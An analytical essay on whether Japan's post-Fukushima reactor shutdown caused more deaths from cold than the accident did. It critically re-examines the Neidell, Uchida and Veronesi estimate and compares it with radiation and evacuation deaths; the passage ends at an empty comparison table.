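# Deaths from Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima as an argument against precautionary AI rules

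## The accident, the shutdown and the precautionary principle

Within fourteen months of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, every reactor in Japan had stopped, and electricity became more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices led to more deaths from cold than the accident had caused. Critics of precautionary regulation use this estimate to argue that halting the reactors killed more people than the meltdown did, that precaution can therefore kill, and that governments should not regulate artificial intelligence by precaution.

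The precautionary principle is a family of rules that can justify protecting against a possible serious harm before it is proven. The economists' paper (the "cold-deaths study") treats Japan's nuclear shutdown as an example of the principle. Whether it was one depends on who stopped the reactors and why.

### The accident

On 11 March 2011 one of the largest earthquakes on record sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. The water cut power to the cooling systems, and the fuel in three of the six reactors melted. Explosions and leaks of radioactive material followed. The evacuation of the zone within 20 km of the plant displaced about 80,000 residents, according to *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, and it killed more people than the radiation did. In February 2026 the government was still working towards lifting evacuation orders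 in parts of six municipalities.

The plant's defences were inadequate. Ferguson and Jansson, in *Regulating Japanese Nuclear Power in the Wake of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, judged the accident preventable because the earthquake and tsunami, though extraordinary, were foreseeable, and stronger regulation could have averted many of the worst outcomes. Any lesson about caution drawn from Fukushima has to start with the lack of caution before the accident.

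### How the reactors stopped

Japan had 54 reactors at the time, of which 37 were running. The earthquake stopped some at once and the others shut down one at a time, without any single decision to close them all. JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), a table from the Japanese nuclear industry's association, dates the outage of Tomari 1 to April 2011, Tomari 2 to August, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 5 to the following January, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 to March, and the last, Tomari 3, to 5 May 2012.

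Japanese reactors have to stop for a routine inspection about every 13 months. After the accident, reactors that stopped no longer restarted, so the whole fleet was shut down within little more than a year.

One plant, Hamaoka, did stop at a politician's request. On 6 May 2011 Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked its operator, Chubu Electric, to suspend operations until it had built better defences, such as seawalls. Government seismologists put the chance of a roughly magnitude 8 earthquake in the region within 30 years at 87%. The request had no legal basis. When a reporter asked about this, Kan replied, "I have simply made a request," according to the transcript from the Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet. Chubu Electric complied, and Hamaoka's last two running reactors stopped a week later.

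On 18 June the industry minister, Banri Kaieda, declared that operators of the other plants had taken adequate measures against severe accidents and called for their idle reactors to restart. The government reversed itself on 11 July. In a statement that day, *Confirmation of the Safety of Nuclear Power Stations in Japan*, Edano, Kaieda and Hosono (2011) announced "stress tests", assessments of how much a plant could withstand beyond what its designers had planned for. The ministers maintained that the running reactors complied with the law and that the idle ones were safe by the same standard. They wrote that operators would still have to carry out the tests, which no existing law required, because many people remained doubtful. Idle reactors had to pass a first stage before restarting, while running reactors could continue operating and would face a second stage later.

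The two stages of the stress tests were a political compromise. According to the press report *New nuclear tests the product of political infighting*, the first reflected Kaieda's wish for quick restarts and the second Kan's insistence on tests as strict as Europe's. The Japan Times' *Nuclear reactor stress tests* (2011) argued that the tests proved Kaieda's June declaration had been a gimmick and the government was not confident in the plants. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan to conduct nuclear plant 'stress tests' amid safety concerns* reported that the governor of Saga, who might otherwise have let two reactors at the Genkai plant restart that July, decided to wait for the results. The same month, a reporter asked the chief cabinet secretary whether all 54 reactors might be down by the following May. So people foresaw the total shutdown ten months ahead, although nobody had ordered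 it.

By early 2012 only five reactors were still running. According to World Nuclear News' *Japanese reactors await restart approvals*, the tsunami or a government request had stopped 17 of the other 49, and the remaining 32 had gone offline for routine inspections and not restarted.

The cold-deaths study leaves out an interruption in the halt. In June 2012 Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, approved the restart of two reactors at the Ohi plant, in Fukui prefecture, after they had passed the first stage. Local opposition had held the plan up since April, and the governor of Fukui wanted the prime minister to argue for it in public. Noda did so at a press conference on 8 June. According to the English text in "The World and Japan" Database (2012), he defended the restart as a way to avert power cuts and sharp rises in electricity prices, and warned that "Japanese society will not be able to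 function" if nuclear generation ended for good. World Nuclear News' *Japan nears zero nuclear again* reports that both reactors were back by July and ran until September 2013. "The shutdown" therefore refers to two periods without any nuclear power, one of about two months in 2012 and one of almost two years from September 2013 to August 2015. Restarting two reactors out of some fifty would not have changed the national electricity bill much, but it shows that the government weighed the harm from idle plants and acted on it.

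After that, a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, kept the rest offline. It began work in September 2012, and its stricter standards took effect in July 2013. An operator now had to apply, pass a review and then pass further inspections. In practice it also needed the consent of local governments, although this has no legal force. The Liberal Democratic Party had returned to power in 2012 intending to restart the reactors quickly, yet only six were in operation in 2020. Koppenborg (2021), in *Nuclear Restart Politics* and then at greater length in a book, attributes much of this to the regulator's independence, arguing that it resisted capture by the industry and that its rules on safety and emergency planning made nuclear power more expensive.

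### Japan did not give up nuclear power

Japan made no lasting decision to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima. The first two reactors to clear the new standards restarted in August and October 2015, and 13 more have followed, most recently Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in early 2026. Yet people often say that Japan abandoned nuclear power, and even the revised version of the cold-deaths study, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2022), refers in a footnote to "the decision to abandon nuclear power production".

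That makes 15 restarted reactors out of the 33 that remain operable. Operators have permanently closed the other 21 of the original 54. Fewer than 15 produce electricity on a given day because reactors still stop for inspections. Mihama 3, Takahama 3 and Genkai 3 were all idle for this reason in early August 2026. Genkai 3 restarted in late October, and Genkai 4 was due to stop in mid-November, according to Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection*.

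Nuclear power supplied 9.4% of Japan's electricity in fiscal year 2024, down from roughly 30% before the accident, and the government is aiming for about 20% in 2040 (Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *10 questions for understanding the current energy situation*, 2026). In June 2026 the ministry proposed replacing up to five ageing reactors by the 2040s and 11 to 14 by the 2050s (World Nuclear News, *Japan proposes replacement of up to 14 nuclear reactors*, 2026).

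Hamaoka, the plant that Kan singled out, is still idle. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified data on the plant's resistance to earthquakes, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two of the reactors, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), an overview by the magazine Nippon.com. These events make Kan's request seem more justified.

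### Why electricity prices rose

Until 2016 Japanese households could not choose their electricity supplier. Each of the country's ten regions had one power company, which had to apply to the ministry to change its household rates and justify the change by its costs, including its dependence on fossil fuels. Between 2007 and the accident this happened once, in late 2008, after a surge in the oil price.

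When the reactors stopped, the power companies brought old coal, gas and oil plants back into service. Fossil fuels' share of electricity generation rose from 62% to 88% in four years. Japan imports nearly all of these fuels. Neidell and colleagues cite a ministry estimate that replacing nuclear power cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP. The companies had to try cutting other costs before they could raise household electricity prices, so the increases came late and in jumps, once or twice per region and on different dates.

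They also differed a lot in size. Before 2011 the nuclear share of a region's electricity ranged from zero to 44%, and the regions that had relied on reactors generally saw the larger increases. Neidell and colleagues give these figures:

| Region | Nuclear share before 2011 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
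| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Regional price increases only loosely matched earlier reliance on nuclear power. Tokyo had a smaller nuclear share than Hokkaido or Kansai but a larger increase. Hokuriku and Shikoku, which are not in the table, had relied heavily on reactors but had relatively small increases, partly because they switched mostly to coal, which was cheap, while Hokkaido burned more oil.

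Okinawa, in the last row, had no reactors to shut down, yet its prices rose by 14%. Oil passed $100 a barrel in 2012 because of political instability in the Middle East, and household rates partly follow the oil price. Subtracting 14 points from every other region's increase would be wrong, because an oil shock raises prices more on a grid that runs entirely on fossil fuel than on one that doesn't. Still, part of the national increase had nothing to do with the reactors, so the statement that "the shutdown raised prices by up to 38%" overstates the shutdown's effect.

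### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has no agreed definition. The OECD survey chapter *The precautionary principle* mentions a count of at least 19 definitions, which range from weak to strong.

Under the weak form of the principle, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, so a government may act before the science is settled if there are reasonable grounds to fear serious damage. The Rio Declaration, which the UN's environment conference adopted in 1992, follows this form. The strong form requires governments to act and shifts the burden of proof to an activity's proponents, who must show that it is safe before it may go ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of academics and activists issued in 1998, is closer to the strong form.

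The cold-deaths study defined the precautionary principle differently in 2019 and 2022. The 2019 version used a strong form, under which "activities should not proceed when the threats of damage are not fully understood". It described this form as generally accepted and cited, among other sources, the Rio Declaration, which is a poor fit. The 2022 version used a weak form, taken from the European Commission's wording of 2000, under which institutions may take protective measures without waiting until a risk is fully apparent. It also dropped the old title and the sentence saying that ceasing nuclear production had done "more harm than good".

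Their criticism of the principle, however, stayed the same. They argue that it covers only the risk of an activity and ignores the risk of whatever replaces it. This is a risk trade-off, in which reducing one risk raises another. If a country stops its reactors, for example, it burns more gas or people heat their homes less. The objection works well against the 2019 definition but is much weaker against the Commission's version, which requires measures to be proportionate, not to aim at zero risk, and to rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. It still has some force there because, as the OECD chapter notes, the Commission never addressed trade-offs between one risk and another. A regulator could count the cost of imported gas and still overlook the danger to old people in cold homes.

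The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes the same point further, arguing that a rule against anything that might cause serious harm gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Such a rule would forbid nuclear power, but it would also forbid coal and gas plants, which pollute the air and warm the climate, and going without electricity, which is dangerous too. Sunstein argues that people who apply the strong form don't notice this because they look at one risk and overlook the others. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* reports this as the "paralysing effect" and describes something similar in debates over nuclear energy, where people often focus on the worst possible accident and neglect the average risk of the alternatives.

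Defenders reply that this is not the principle they hold. The policy scholar Andy Stirling, whom the same chapter quotes, says that precaution "is about steering innovation, not blocking it". A regulator can require tests, start small, monitor, and change course. The European Environment Agency argues that waiting for proof also harms people, because in most of the cases it studied, the harm had already spread by the time there was strong evidence of it.

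This defence seems right, but it works by giving up the strong form of the principle. The modest form that remains rebuts one bad argument, that we should do nothing without proof. It doesn't settle how much protection is worth how much harm, which requires measuring the trade-off, as the cold-deaths study tried to do.

### Was the shutdown precautionary?

Neither Kan's announcement on Hamaoka nor the ministers' statement of July 2011 mentions the precautionary principle. This is only weak evidence that the government didn't apply the principle, since it could have done so without naming it.

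The Hamaoka shutdown best fits the weak form of the precautionary principle, though it may not count as precaution at all. The OECD chapter separates precaution from prevention, which deals with risks that experts can already quantify. The chance of a major earthquake had been put at 87%, although nobody had a comparable figure for what the earthquake would do to the reactors.

The stress tests only partly fit the strong form of the precautionary principle. Operators of idle reactors now bore the burden of proof, as the strong form demands. But identical reactors that happened to be between inspections could keep running, which a rule forbidding an activity until it is shown to be safe would not allow. The ministers also said that the plants were safe but the public was not convinced, and did not cite scientific uncertainty as a reason for the tests.

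The 2013 standards come closest to strong precaution, because a reactor now stays off until its operator has shown that it meets them. But plants can meet them. By August 2026 operators had applied for 25 reactors, and the regulator had approved 18 and rejected one. Much ordinary licensing also requires applicants to show that they meet an achievable standard.

So the strong definition of 2019 fits only parts of the shutdown. The weak one would have permitted what Japan did, but equally a restart of the reactors in the summer of 2011, as Kaieda wanted. Much of the shutdown happened because ministers wanted to restart the plants, the public no longer believed them, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement. Noda did talk about electricity prices, but a governor who withheld consent answered to the people living near the plant, and most of the households paying for the imported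 gas lived elsewhere.

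## How higher electricity prices were linked to deaths from cold

Neidell and colleagues inferred the deaths statistically, by testing whether cold weather killed more people when electricity cost more. They concluded that the price increases caused 1,280 deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014, which would mean more than 4,500 in all of Japan. Expensive heating probably does kill people, and a study of American winters supports this. But the Japanese estimate is very uncertain, and the true number could be several times lower or higher.

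### The data

The economists collected data from 2007 to 2014 for 20 large cities and central Tokyo, which together have 35.2 million people, or 28% of Japan's population. For each city and month, they had the household electricity price, average household spending on electricity, the number of deaths, and hourly temperatures. All cities in a region had the same prices, so the data include only seven separate price histories.

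Most Japanese homes use electric air conditioners for heating as well as cooling, so a higher electricity price can mean a colder home. Kerosene and gas heaters are more common in the northern regions of Hokkaido and Tohoku.

The spending figures leave out people who live alone, because the survey included too few of them in each city, but the mortality figures include them. The omission is unfortunate because old people living alone are probably among those most at risk in a cold home.

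### From prices to deaths in three regressions

A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other factors constant. The cold-deaths study has one regression for electricity use, one for cold, and one that combines price and cold.

The regression for electricity use is

log(spending) = δ × log(price two months earlier) + controls

Because spending and price are both in logarithms, δ is the percentage change in spending that goes with a 1% change in price. Spending is price times the quantity of electricity used, so the price elasticity of that quantity is δ − 1. The estimate was −0.303, meaning households used about 3% less electricity when the price rose by 10%. This estimate uses the price from two months earlier because households learn what they are paying only when the bill arrives. With the current month's price, the elasticity was −0.163 and statistically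 indistinguishable from zero. With the price from two months earlier, the elasticity in winter (October to March) was −0.249.

The regression for cold is

log(mortality) = Σ αᵢ × hoursᵢ + controls

Here hoursᵢ is the number of hours that a city spent in temperature band i during the current and previous month, and αᵢ is the effect of an hour in that band relative to an hour at a mild 15–19°C. Each hour below 0°C raised the month's mortality by 0.028%, or 0.67% for a full day, and each hour at 0–4°C raised it by 0.027%. The extra deaths came mainly from cardiovascular disease. Heat had no clear effect, probably because over 90% of homes in these cities have air conditioning.

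The combined regression adds the electricity price, both by itself and multiplied by the hours in each band:

log(mortality) = Σ α′ᵢ × hoursᵢ + δ′ × log(price) + Σ λᵢ × hoursᵢ × log(price) + controls

The interaction coefficient for each temperature band, λ, measures how much deadlier an hour in that band becomes when electricity costs more. If people die because they cannot afford heating, λ should be positive in the cold bands and about zero in the mild ones. The published table, which multiplies coefficients by 100, lists 0.108 for hours below 0°C, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.038. The actual coefficient is therefore 0.00108, which means a 10% price rise adds about 0.01% to the month's mortality for every hour below freezing.

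All three regressions also contain fixed effects, which are separate baselines for particular places and times. The combined regression has one for each city in each calendar month, one for each city in each year, and one for each month nationwide. These account for a city's usual winter peak in deaths, a local recession, or a national influenza wave. The estimate therefore comes from comparing colder and milder spells in the same city, which shows whether the cold killed more people when electricity was expensive.

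The interaction coefficient held up in most of the checks that Neidell and colleagues ran. It changed little when they controlled for air pollution and wind chill (0.106) or left out Tohoku (0.101), and it rose to 0.181 when they removed the city-by-year baselines. It also stayed significant under a method designed for samples with few independent units, which matters because the data contain only seven price histories. They found the effect for deaths from cardiovascular disease, though only at the 10% significance level, but not for deaths from respiratory disease.

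### Rebuilding the death toll

The published inputs are enough to check the count roughly. The 21 cities had about 310,000 deaths a year, or 25,800 a month. They had 237 hours a year below freezing, and the price rose by an average of 5.8% a year. Multiplying these by the interaction coefficient gives

0.00108 × 237 × 0.058 × 25,800 ≈ 380 deaths a year

The published figure is 320, or 19% of the 1,683 deaths a year that the economists attribute to temperatures below 0°C. It is lower than 380 partly because they used a separate coefficient for each of five age groups. They supply those coefficients only on request, so a reader cannot reproduce the 320 exactly. The calculation that gave 380 used 237 hours below freezing, but the paper's descriptive statistics give an average of 173 for 2007–2014, which would lower the result to 280.

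At 320 deaths a year, the four-year total for the cities is 1,280. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, so dividing by 0.28 gives about 4,570 deaths nationwide, reported as "over 4,500". Extending the estimate this way assumes that the rest of the country has the same temperatures and responds to prices and cold in the same way. Rural Japan has an older population and much of it is colder, which would raise the number, but the cold north also burns more kerosene, which would lower it.

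The calculations in the rest of this section use the paper's published tables but do not appear in the paper.

### The margin of error and the missing effect at 0–4°C

Chance error in the interaction coefficient alone makes the death toll very uncertain. The coefficient's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.034 to 0.182, which gives a range of about 400 to 2,200 deaths around the estimate of 1,280, and roughly 1,400 to 7,700 for the whole country. Neidell and colleagues give no such range for their death toll, and neither do people who quote "4,500 deaths".

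A bigger problem is that the effect shows up in only one of the two temperature bands where it should. Hours at 0–4°C also kill, and there are about five times as many of them:

| | Below 0°C | 0–4°C |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a year, 2007–2014 | 173 | 882 |
| Extra mortality per hour | 0.028% | 0.027% |
| Interaction coefficient (standard error) | 0.108 (0.038) | −0.049 (0.045) |
| Implied change in deaths a year from a 5.8% price rise | +280 | −650 |

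The coefficient for 0–4°C is not significantly different from zero, and its confidence interval runs from 1,800 fewer deaths a year to 500 more. The point estimates in the right-hand column imply that expensive electricity prevented more deaths in this band than it caused below freezing, but they are not a good reason to believe that it did. The economists left the band out of their total because the coefficient was not significant. However, this assumes that the effect there is exactly zero, when the data don't show whether the two bands together add up to more deaths or fewer.

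They had predicted an effect only in the bands where temperature itself causes deaths, and they write, "This is precisely the pattern we find." That overstates the match, because they predicted an effect in both cold bands and found it in only one. Blankets and warm clothes may be enough at 3°C but not at −3°C, though the regressions don't test this.

### Sapporo and kerosene

Sapporo accounts for about 60% of the sample's total exposure to freezing temperatures, although its 1.9 million or so people make up roughly 5% of the sample. It has about 2,000 hours a year below 0°C, compared with 43 in the Tokyo region. It is also the only city in the sample from Hokkaido, where many households heat with kerosene. A higher electricity price doesn't make a kerosene heater more expensive to run, but it does leave the household with less money for fuel.

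Neidell and colleagues anticipated this objection and re-estimated the regression without Hokkaido. The interaction coefficient rose to 0.148, so Sapporo alone does not produce the result. But the coefficient's standard error nearly doubled to 0.072, so the estimate is only just statistically significant.

Their reply also supports the coefficient more than the death toll. Without Sapporo, the average resident of the remaining cities experiences only about 70 freezing hours a year. Even at the higher coefficient, that gives about 140 deaths a year, half of the 280 that the same method gives for all 21 cities.

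### What else could have made cold deadlier after 2011

The fixed effects control for anything that raised or lowered deaths in general, but not for other factors that made *cold weather* deadlier in the same years as electricity became more expensive. At least two such factors could have played a role.

The estimated effect of electricity prices on deaths may partly reflect the oil shock of 2012 and the campaign to save electricity after the accident. If the oil shock also made kerosene more expensive, people in Sapporo may have heated less because of that, and the regression would wrongly count the resulting deaths as an effect of electricity prices. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) attributes only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use to higher prices. If appeals to save power led some people to turn down the heating on freezing days, part of the interaction coefficient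 is due to the campaign rather than the price.

A natural check would be to let the effect of cold change after March 2011 for reasons unrelated to price, and see whether the interaction coefficient still holds. None of the reported checks does this. The test would be demanding because prices rose in every region after the accident, and the seven price histories may not differ enough to separate the effect of price from that of other changes after the accident.

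### Which price rise to count

Part of the price increase had nothing to do with the reactors, as the 14% rise in Okinawa shows. The death toll is proportional to the price rise, so for every tenth of the rise that came from oil, 128 of the 1,280 deaths should not count against the shutdown.

A larger correction raises the toll. For each year, the economists counted only the price change since the year before, but a household in 2014 was paying for all the increases since the accident. Four rises of 5.8% leave the price about 25% higher. If the rises had been evenly spaced, counting them cumulatively would give 3,200 deaths in the 21 cities instead of 1,280. Most of the increase came after 2011, so about 2,600 is more realistic. On this point, Neidell and colleagues were right to describe their figure as "at least" 1,280.

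However, the cumulative figure makes the interaction coefficient look too large. Given the elasticity of −0.249, a 25% price rise would cut winter electricity use by about 6%. According to the interaction coefficient, the same rise would add about 0.025% to monthly mortality for each freezing hour, almost as much as the average effect of such an hour over the whole period (0.028%). So a 6% cut in electricity use would have made freezing weather roughly twice as deadly. The 6% is an average, so a few frail people may have turned their heating off altogether, and the spending data leave out people who lived alone. Still, this is a very large effect from a small cut, and the true coefficient is probably nearer the bottom of its range than the top.

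### Evidence from American winters

The best independent support comes from the United States. *The Mortality Effects of Winter Heating Prices* (Chirakijja, Jayachandran and Ong, 2023) compares American counties that heat mostly with natural gas to those that heat mostly with electricity. Between 2005 and 2010, the price of gas fell by 42% relative to electricity, largely because of the shale gas boom. Heating therefore became cheaper in the gas counties relative to the electric ones, for reasons that had little to do with residents' health.

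Winter mortality fell where heating became cheaper. A 10% lower heating price reduced winter deaths by about 0.3% (an elasticity of 0.032). At that rate, the whole fall in the gas price meant 12,500 fewer deaths a year.

The pattern of deaths in Chirakijja and colleagues' study fits the explanation better than the pattern in Japan does. The effect came from causes of death that peak in winter, above all heart and lung disease, and was close to zero for other causes and outside winter. It appeared larger in poor counties, although not every measure of poverty showed this clearly. Cheaper heating did more than postpone deaths by a few weeks, because the reduction remained when the researchers added up deaths over the following three months, though the evidence was weaker over six months. The cold-deaths study covers only the previous month's weather, so it provides less evidence on whether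 people would have died soon anyway.

Chirakijja and colleagues also point out that they could isolate the price of heating, an advantage over the Japanese study because a general rise in electricity prices might affect health in other ways.

The elasticity from the American study offers a rough check on the Japanese total. If deaths were spread evenly over the year, about 130,000 of the 21 cities' yearly deaths would fall between November and March, and a 5.8% price rise would cause about 240 deaths a year, not far below the published 320. The comparison is loose, because American homes are different and the price of electricity is not the price of heating for a family with a kerosene stove. But it suggests that the published total is plausible in size, even though the Japanese regressions attribute all of the deaths to temperatures below freezing and none to 0–4°C. The American study is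 better evidence than the Japanese interaction coefficient for the claim that the higher prices killed thousands of people in Japan.

Few researchers have examined the Japanese estimate in print. Chirakijja and colleagues commented on it briefly in a paper on a related question, as did He and Tanaka, but neither group re-ran the regressions. There seems to be no published critique devoted to the estimate, and no replication.

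### One result, three titles

The paper first circulated as *Extreme Weather Events, Mortality, and Energy Prices*. The title first mentioned the precautionary principle in the October 2019 version, whose abstract ended with the statement that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

The *Journal of Health Economics* received the paper in November 2020 and accepted it in July 2021. By then Neidell and colleagues had removed the precautionary principle from the title and the comparison with the accident from the abstract. They still write in the body of the article that the estimated deaths from higher prices outweigh those from the accident. The main coefficients and both death tolls are the same in every version from 2019 on, so only the presentation became more cautious.

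In April 2020 the Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a research brief based on the earlier 2019 version. The brief repeated the claim that stopping nuclear production "has contributed to more deaths than the accident itself".

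## Deaths from the accident, the evacuation and the shutdown compared

Higher electricity prices probably caused more deaths than the Fukushima accident, but only if the estimate for 21 cities holds for all of Japan. Even then, this comparison is a poor test of the shutdown. Japan kept its other reactors off after the accident had already happened, so the shutdown could only prevent future accidents. Its harm should be weighed against the harm those accidents might have caused.

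Neither toll includes the earthquake and tsunami themselves, which killed more than 20,000 people.

### Radiation

The cold-deaths study puts deaths from radiation at 130. This figure is a projection of cancer deaths over the decades after the accident, taken from Ten Hoeve and Jacobson's *Worldwide health effects of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident* (2012).

Ten Hoeve and Jacobson fed estimates of the plant's emissions into a global model of the atmosphere and compared the results with readings from nuclear test-ban monitoring stations. About 81% of the caesium came down over the sea. They calculated how much radioactive iodine and caesium people breathed in, and how much radiation reached them from the air and the ground. They then converted doses into deaths using the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each extra unit of radiation adds the same risk of cancer however small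 the total dose. They estimated about 100 deaths, which they raised to 130 to allow for contaminated food, using a ratio from a study of Chernobyl. Over 90% of the deaths would be in Japan.

The estimate ranges from 15 to 1,100 deaths, and the linear model behind it is disputed. Researchers have shown that radiation raises cancer risk at doses above 100 millisieverts (mSv), but at lower doses they have neither shown an effect nor ruled one out.

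Critics have called the projection both too high and too low. The Breakthrough Institute's opinion piece *Fukushima Death Toll Projections Based on Junk Science* dismisses it as "worse than useless" scaremongering. A published reply, *Accounting for long-term doses in "worldwide health effects"*, argues that Ten Hoeve and Jacobson left out the long-term dose from caesium in the environment, and that after correcting for this and for some errors in the other direction, the middle estimate is probably closer to 1,000 deaths.

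The second objection looks right. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson did calculate exposure from the ground over 50 years, but their equations assume that weathering halves the caesium every 14 days, so almost none would be left after a year. Yet they also write that land around the plant may be unsafe to live on for decades.

In its 2020 report, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, estimated doses that were lower than its earlier estimates or about the same, and concluded that any future increase in cancer is "unlikely to be discernible", according to the UN Information Service (2021). Doctors have found many thyroid cancers in children from the area, but the committee thinks this is because very sensitive screening detected abnormalities that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

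Hamaoka of Keio University, a critic of the report, points out that UNSCEAR itself distinguishes "not discernible" from zero. For girls exposed before birth or up to the age of five, the committee's dose estimates imply about 16 to 50 extra thyroid cancers, too few for a statistical study to detect. A thousand extra cancer deaths spread over fifty years and a whole country would be just as hard to detect, so UNSCEAR's conclusion is compatible with both 130 deaths and 1,000.

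People who want a lower death toll often cite the one death that Japan has officially attributed to radiation. In 2018 the government decided that a plant worker's lung cancer was work-related and that his family should receive compensation. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *「電離放射線障害の業務上外に関する検討会」の検討結果及び労災認定について* (2018), the man had done radiation work for about 28 years and had received 195 mSv, only 74 of it after the accident. The ministry's criteria for compensating lung cancer are a dose of at least 100 mSv and a delay of at least five years, with other causes such as smoking also considered. Meeting these criteria cannot establish what caused one man's cancer, so the ruling shows less than typical coverage such as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Japanese Government Acknowledges First Fukushima Radiation Death* suggests. Conca (2018), in *No, The Cancer Death Was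 Probably Not From Fukushima*, thinks the accident probably had nothing to do with the man's cancer.

The count of one is also out of date. The ministry recognised two throat cancers in 2021, and one of the two men had died, according to Oncology News' *Fukushima nuclear disaster linked to its first cases of throat cancer*. By 2026 the number of recognised illnesses among workers, fatal or not, had reached 17, including eight cases of leukaemia, according to Adnkronos' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation*. The 2022 version of the cold-deaths study still states that radiation has caused no directly attributable deaths.

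### Evacuation

Far more people died from the evacuation than from radiation. Neidell and colleagues put the number at 1,232 as of March 2015, citing the newspaper Tokyo Shimbun. The article they cite is from March 2016, and its headline gives a newer total of 1,368. Their introduction doesn't mention the evacuation and compares the 4,500 deaths from higher prices only with the 130 from radiation. They give the figure of 1,232 only near the end of the paper.

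The official count is higher, at 2,350 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima Prefecture by the end of 2025, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災における震災関連死の死者数* (2026). Of those who died, 2,112 were aged 66 or over. The Japanese government counts a death as disaster-related if the person died from an injury that got worse or an illness brought on by the physical strain of life as an evacuee, and the authorities accept the death as a result of the disaster.

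Most of the 2,350 deaths seem to have resulted from the nuclear accident, though some of these people had fled the tsunami and would have died anyway. Seven municipalities that lie at least partly within 20 km of the plant account for 1,965 of the deaths. The timing also suggests that the accident was the main cause. In neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami did much more damage, 85% of the 932 disaster-related deaths came within three months. In Fukushima only 31% did, and about 940 people died more than a year after the disaster, when many residents still could not go home. The true toll of the nuclear evacuation is therefore probably between 1,368 and 2,350.

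Even the official count may miss some of the harm, since it is unlikely to include a stroke ten years later. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, UNSCEAR notes that cardiovascular and metabolic illness increased among evacuees, probably because of changes in their lives rather than radiation.

The best evidence on how the evacuation killed people comes from nursing homes. In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) studied how evacuation affected mortality, using the records of 715 people admitted to five homes in the city of Minamisoma. *Long-term outcomes of patients evacuated from hospitals* reports that of 328 residents who left five homes there, 20 to 30 km from the plant, 75 (23%) were dead by the end of 2011, a little over nine months later. Nursing-home residents die at a high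 rate in any year, so the evacuation did not cause all 75 deaths.

Murakami and colleagues, in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, compared the two dangers directly. They studied 191 residents and 184 staff of three homes and measured each risk in days of life expectancy lost:

| Scenario | Source of the risk | Days of life lost, all people together |
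|---|---|---|
| Evacuation on 22 March 2011, as happened | Evacuation (residents only) | 11,000 |
| Evacuation three months later, on 20 June | Radiation | 27 |
| Exposure to 20 mSv | Radiation | 1,100 |
| Exposure to 100 mSv | Radiation | 5,800 |

The hurried evacuation shortened the lives of nursing home residents by an average of 58 days. The total loss was about twice what a dose of 100 mSv would have caused among residents and staff together. Waiting three months to arrange transport and proper care would have added almost no radiation risk, so the deaths were due more to the haste than to the decision to move people. The result doesn't apply to healthy adults, who travel safely, or to children, who are more sensitive to radiation.

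Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimate that the evacuation prevented 28 cancer deaths in the population as a whole, with a range of 3 to 245. By the time they wrote, municipalities had certified nearly 600 disaster-related deaths. If the reply to their paper is right about caesium, the evacuation prevented more deaths than they thought, though probably still fewer than it caused. This comparison is based on the amount of radioactivity actually released, but in March 2011 three reactors were out of control and nobody knew how much more would escape.

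### Other deaths from the shutdown

The shutdown may have caused deaths from heat as well as cold. A study by He and Tanaka found that the campaigns to save electricity increased mortality in hot weather, when people need air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of heat. They suggest that the two results differ because appeals to save energy explain more of the fall in electricity use on hot days than prices do. This is plausible, since a household may ignore a slightly higher bill in August but follow an official request to use less electricity.

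It is less clear whether deaths from the electricity-saving campaign should count as deaths from the shutdown. Japan needed to save electricity because its reactors were offline, but the government could have exempted old people from the campaign or urged them to keep cooling their homes.

Burning more fossil fuel also pollutes the air. Neidell and colleagues point to research on the United States and Germany, where particle pollution rose after nuclear plants closed. Germany is the closer parallel because it phased out nuclear power in response to Fukushima. Neidell and colleagues' own estimate for Japan leaves out deaths from pollution, so in this respect it understates the deaths caused by the shutdown.

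How much more harm fossil fuels do than nuclear power depends on the fuel. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Thousands still at risk of death according to first estimate* quotes the physicist Burton Richter, who commented on Ten Hoeve and Jacobson's paper that nuclear power, even counting the accident, is "much less damaging to health than coal and somewhat better than gas". Japan's biggest regions mostly switched to gas. Between 2010 and 2014, gas's share of generation rose by 23 percentage points in the Tokyo region and 26 in Kansai, while coal's rose by 7 and 3. In Hokkaido, the shares of coal and oil each rose by 20 points. The German figures would therefore be a bad guide to Japan unless someone adjusted them for fuel, wind and population.

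### Do the shutdown's deaths outnumber the accident's?

These counts overlap, so they should not all be added together. The 1,280 deaths in the cities are part of the national 4,500. The newspaper's evacuation deaths are mostly or entirely part of the official 2,350. Deaths from higher prices and from the energy-saving campaigns may also overlap, because both led people to use less electricity in the same years. Pollution deaths could in principle be added, though the same fatal winter heart attack may be counted in studies of both pollution and cold.

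| | Low | Figure in the cold-deaths study | High |
|---|---|---|---|
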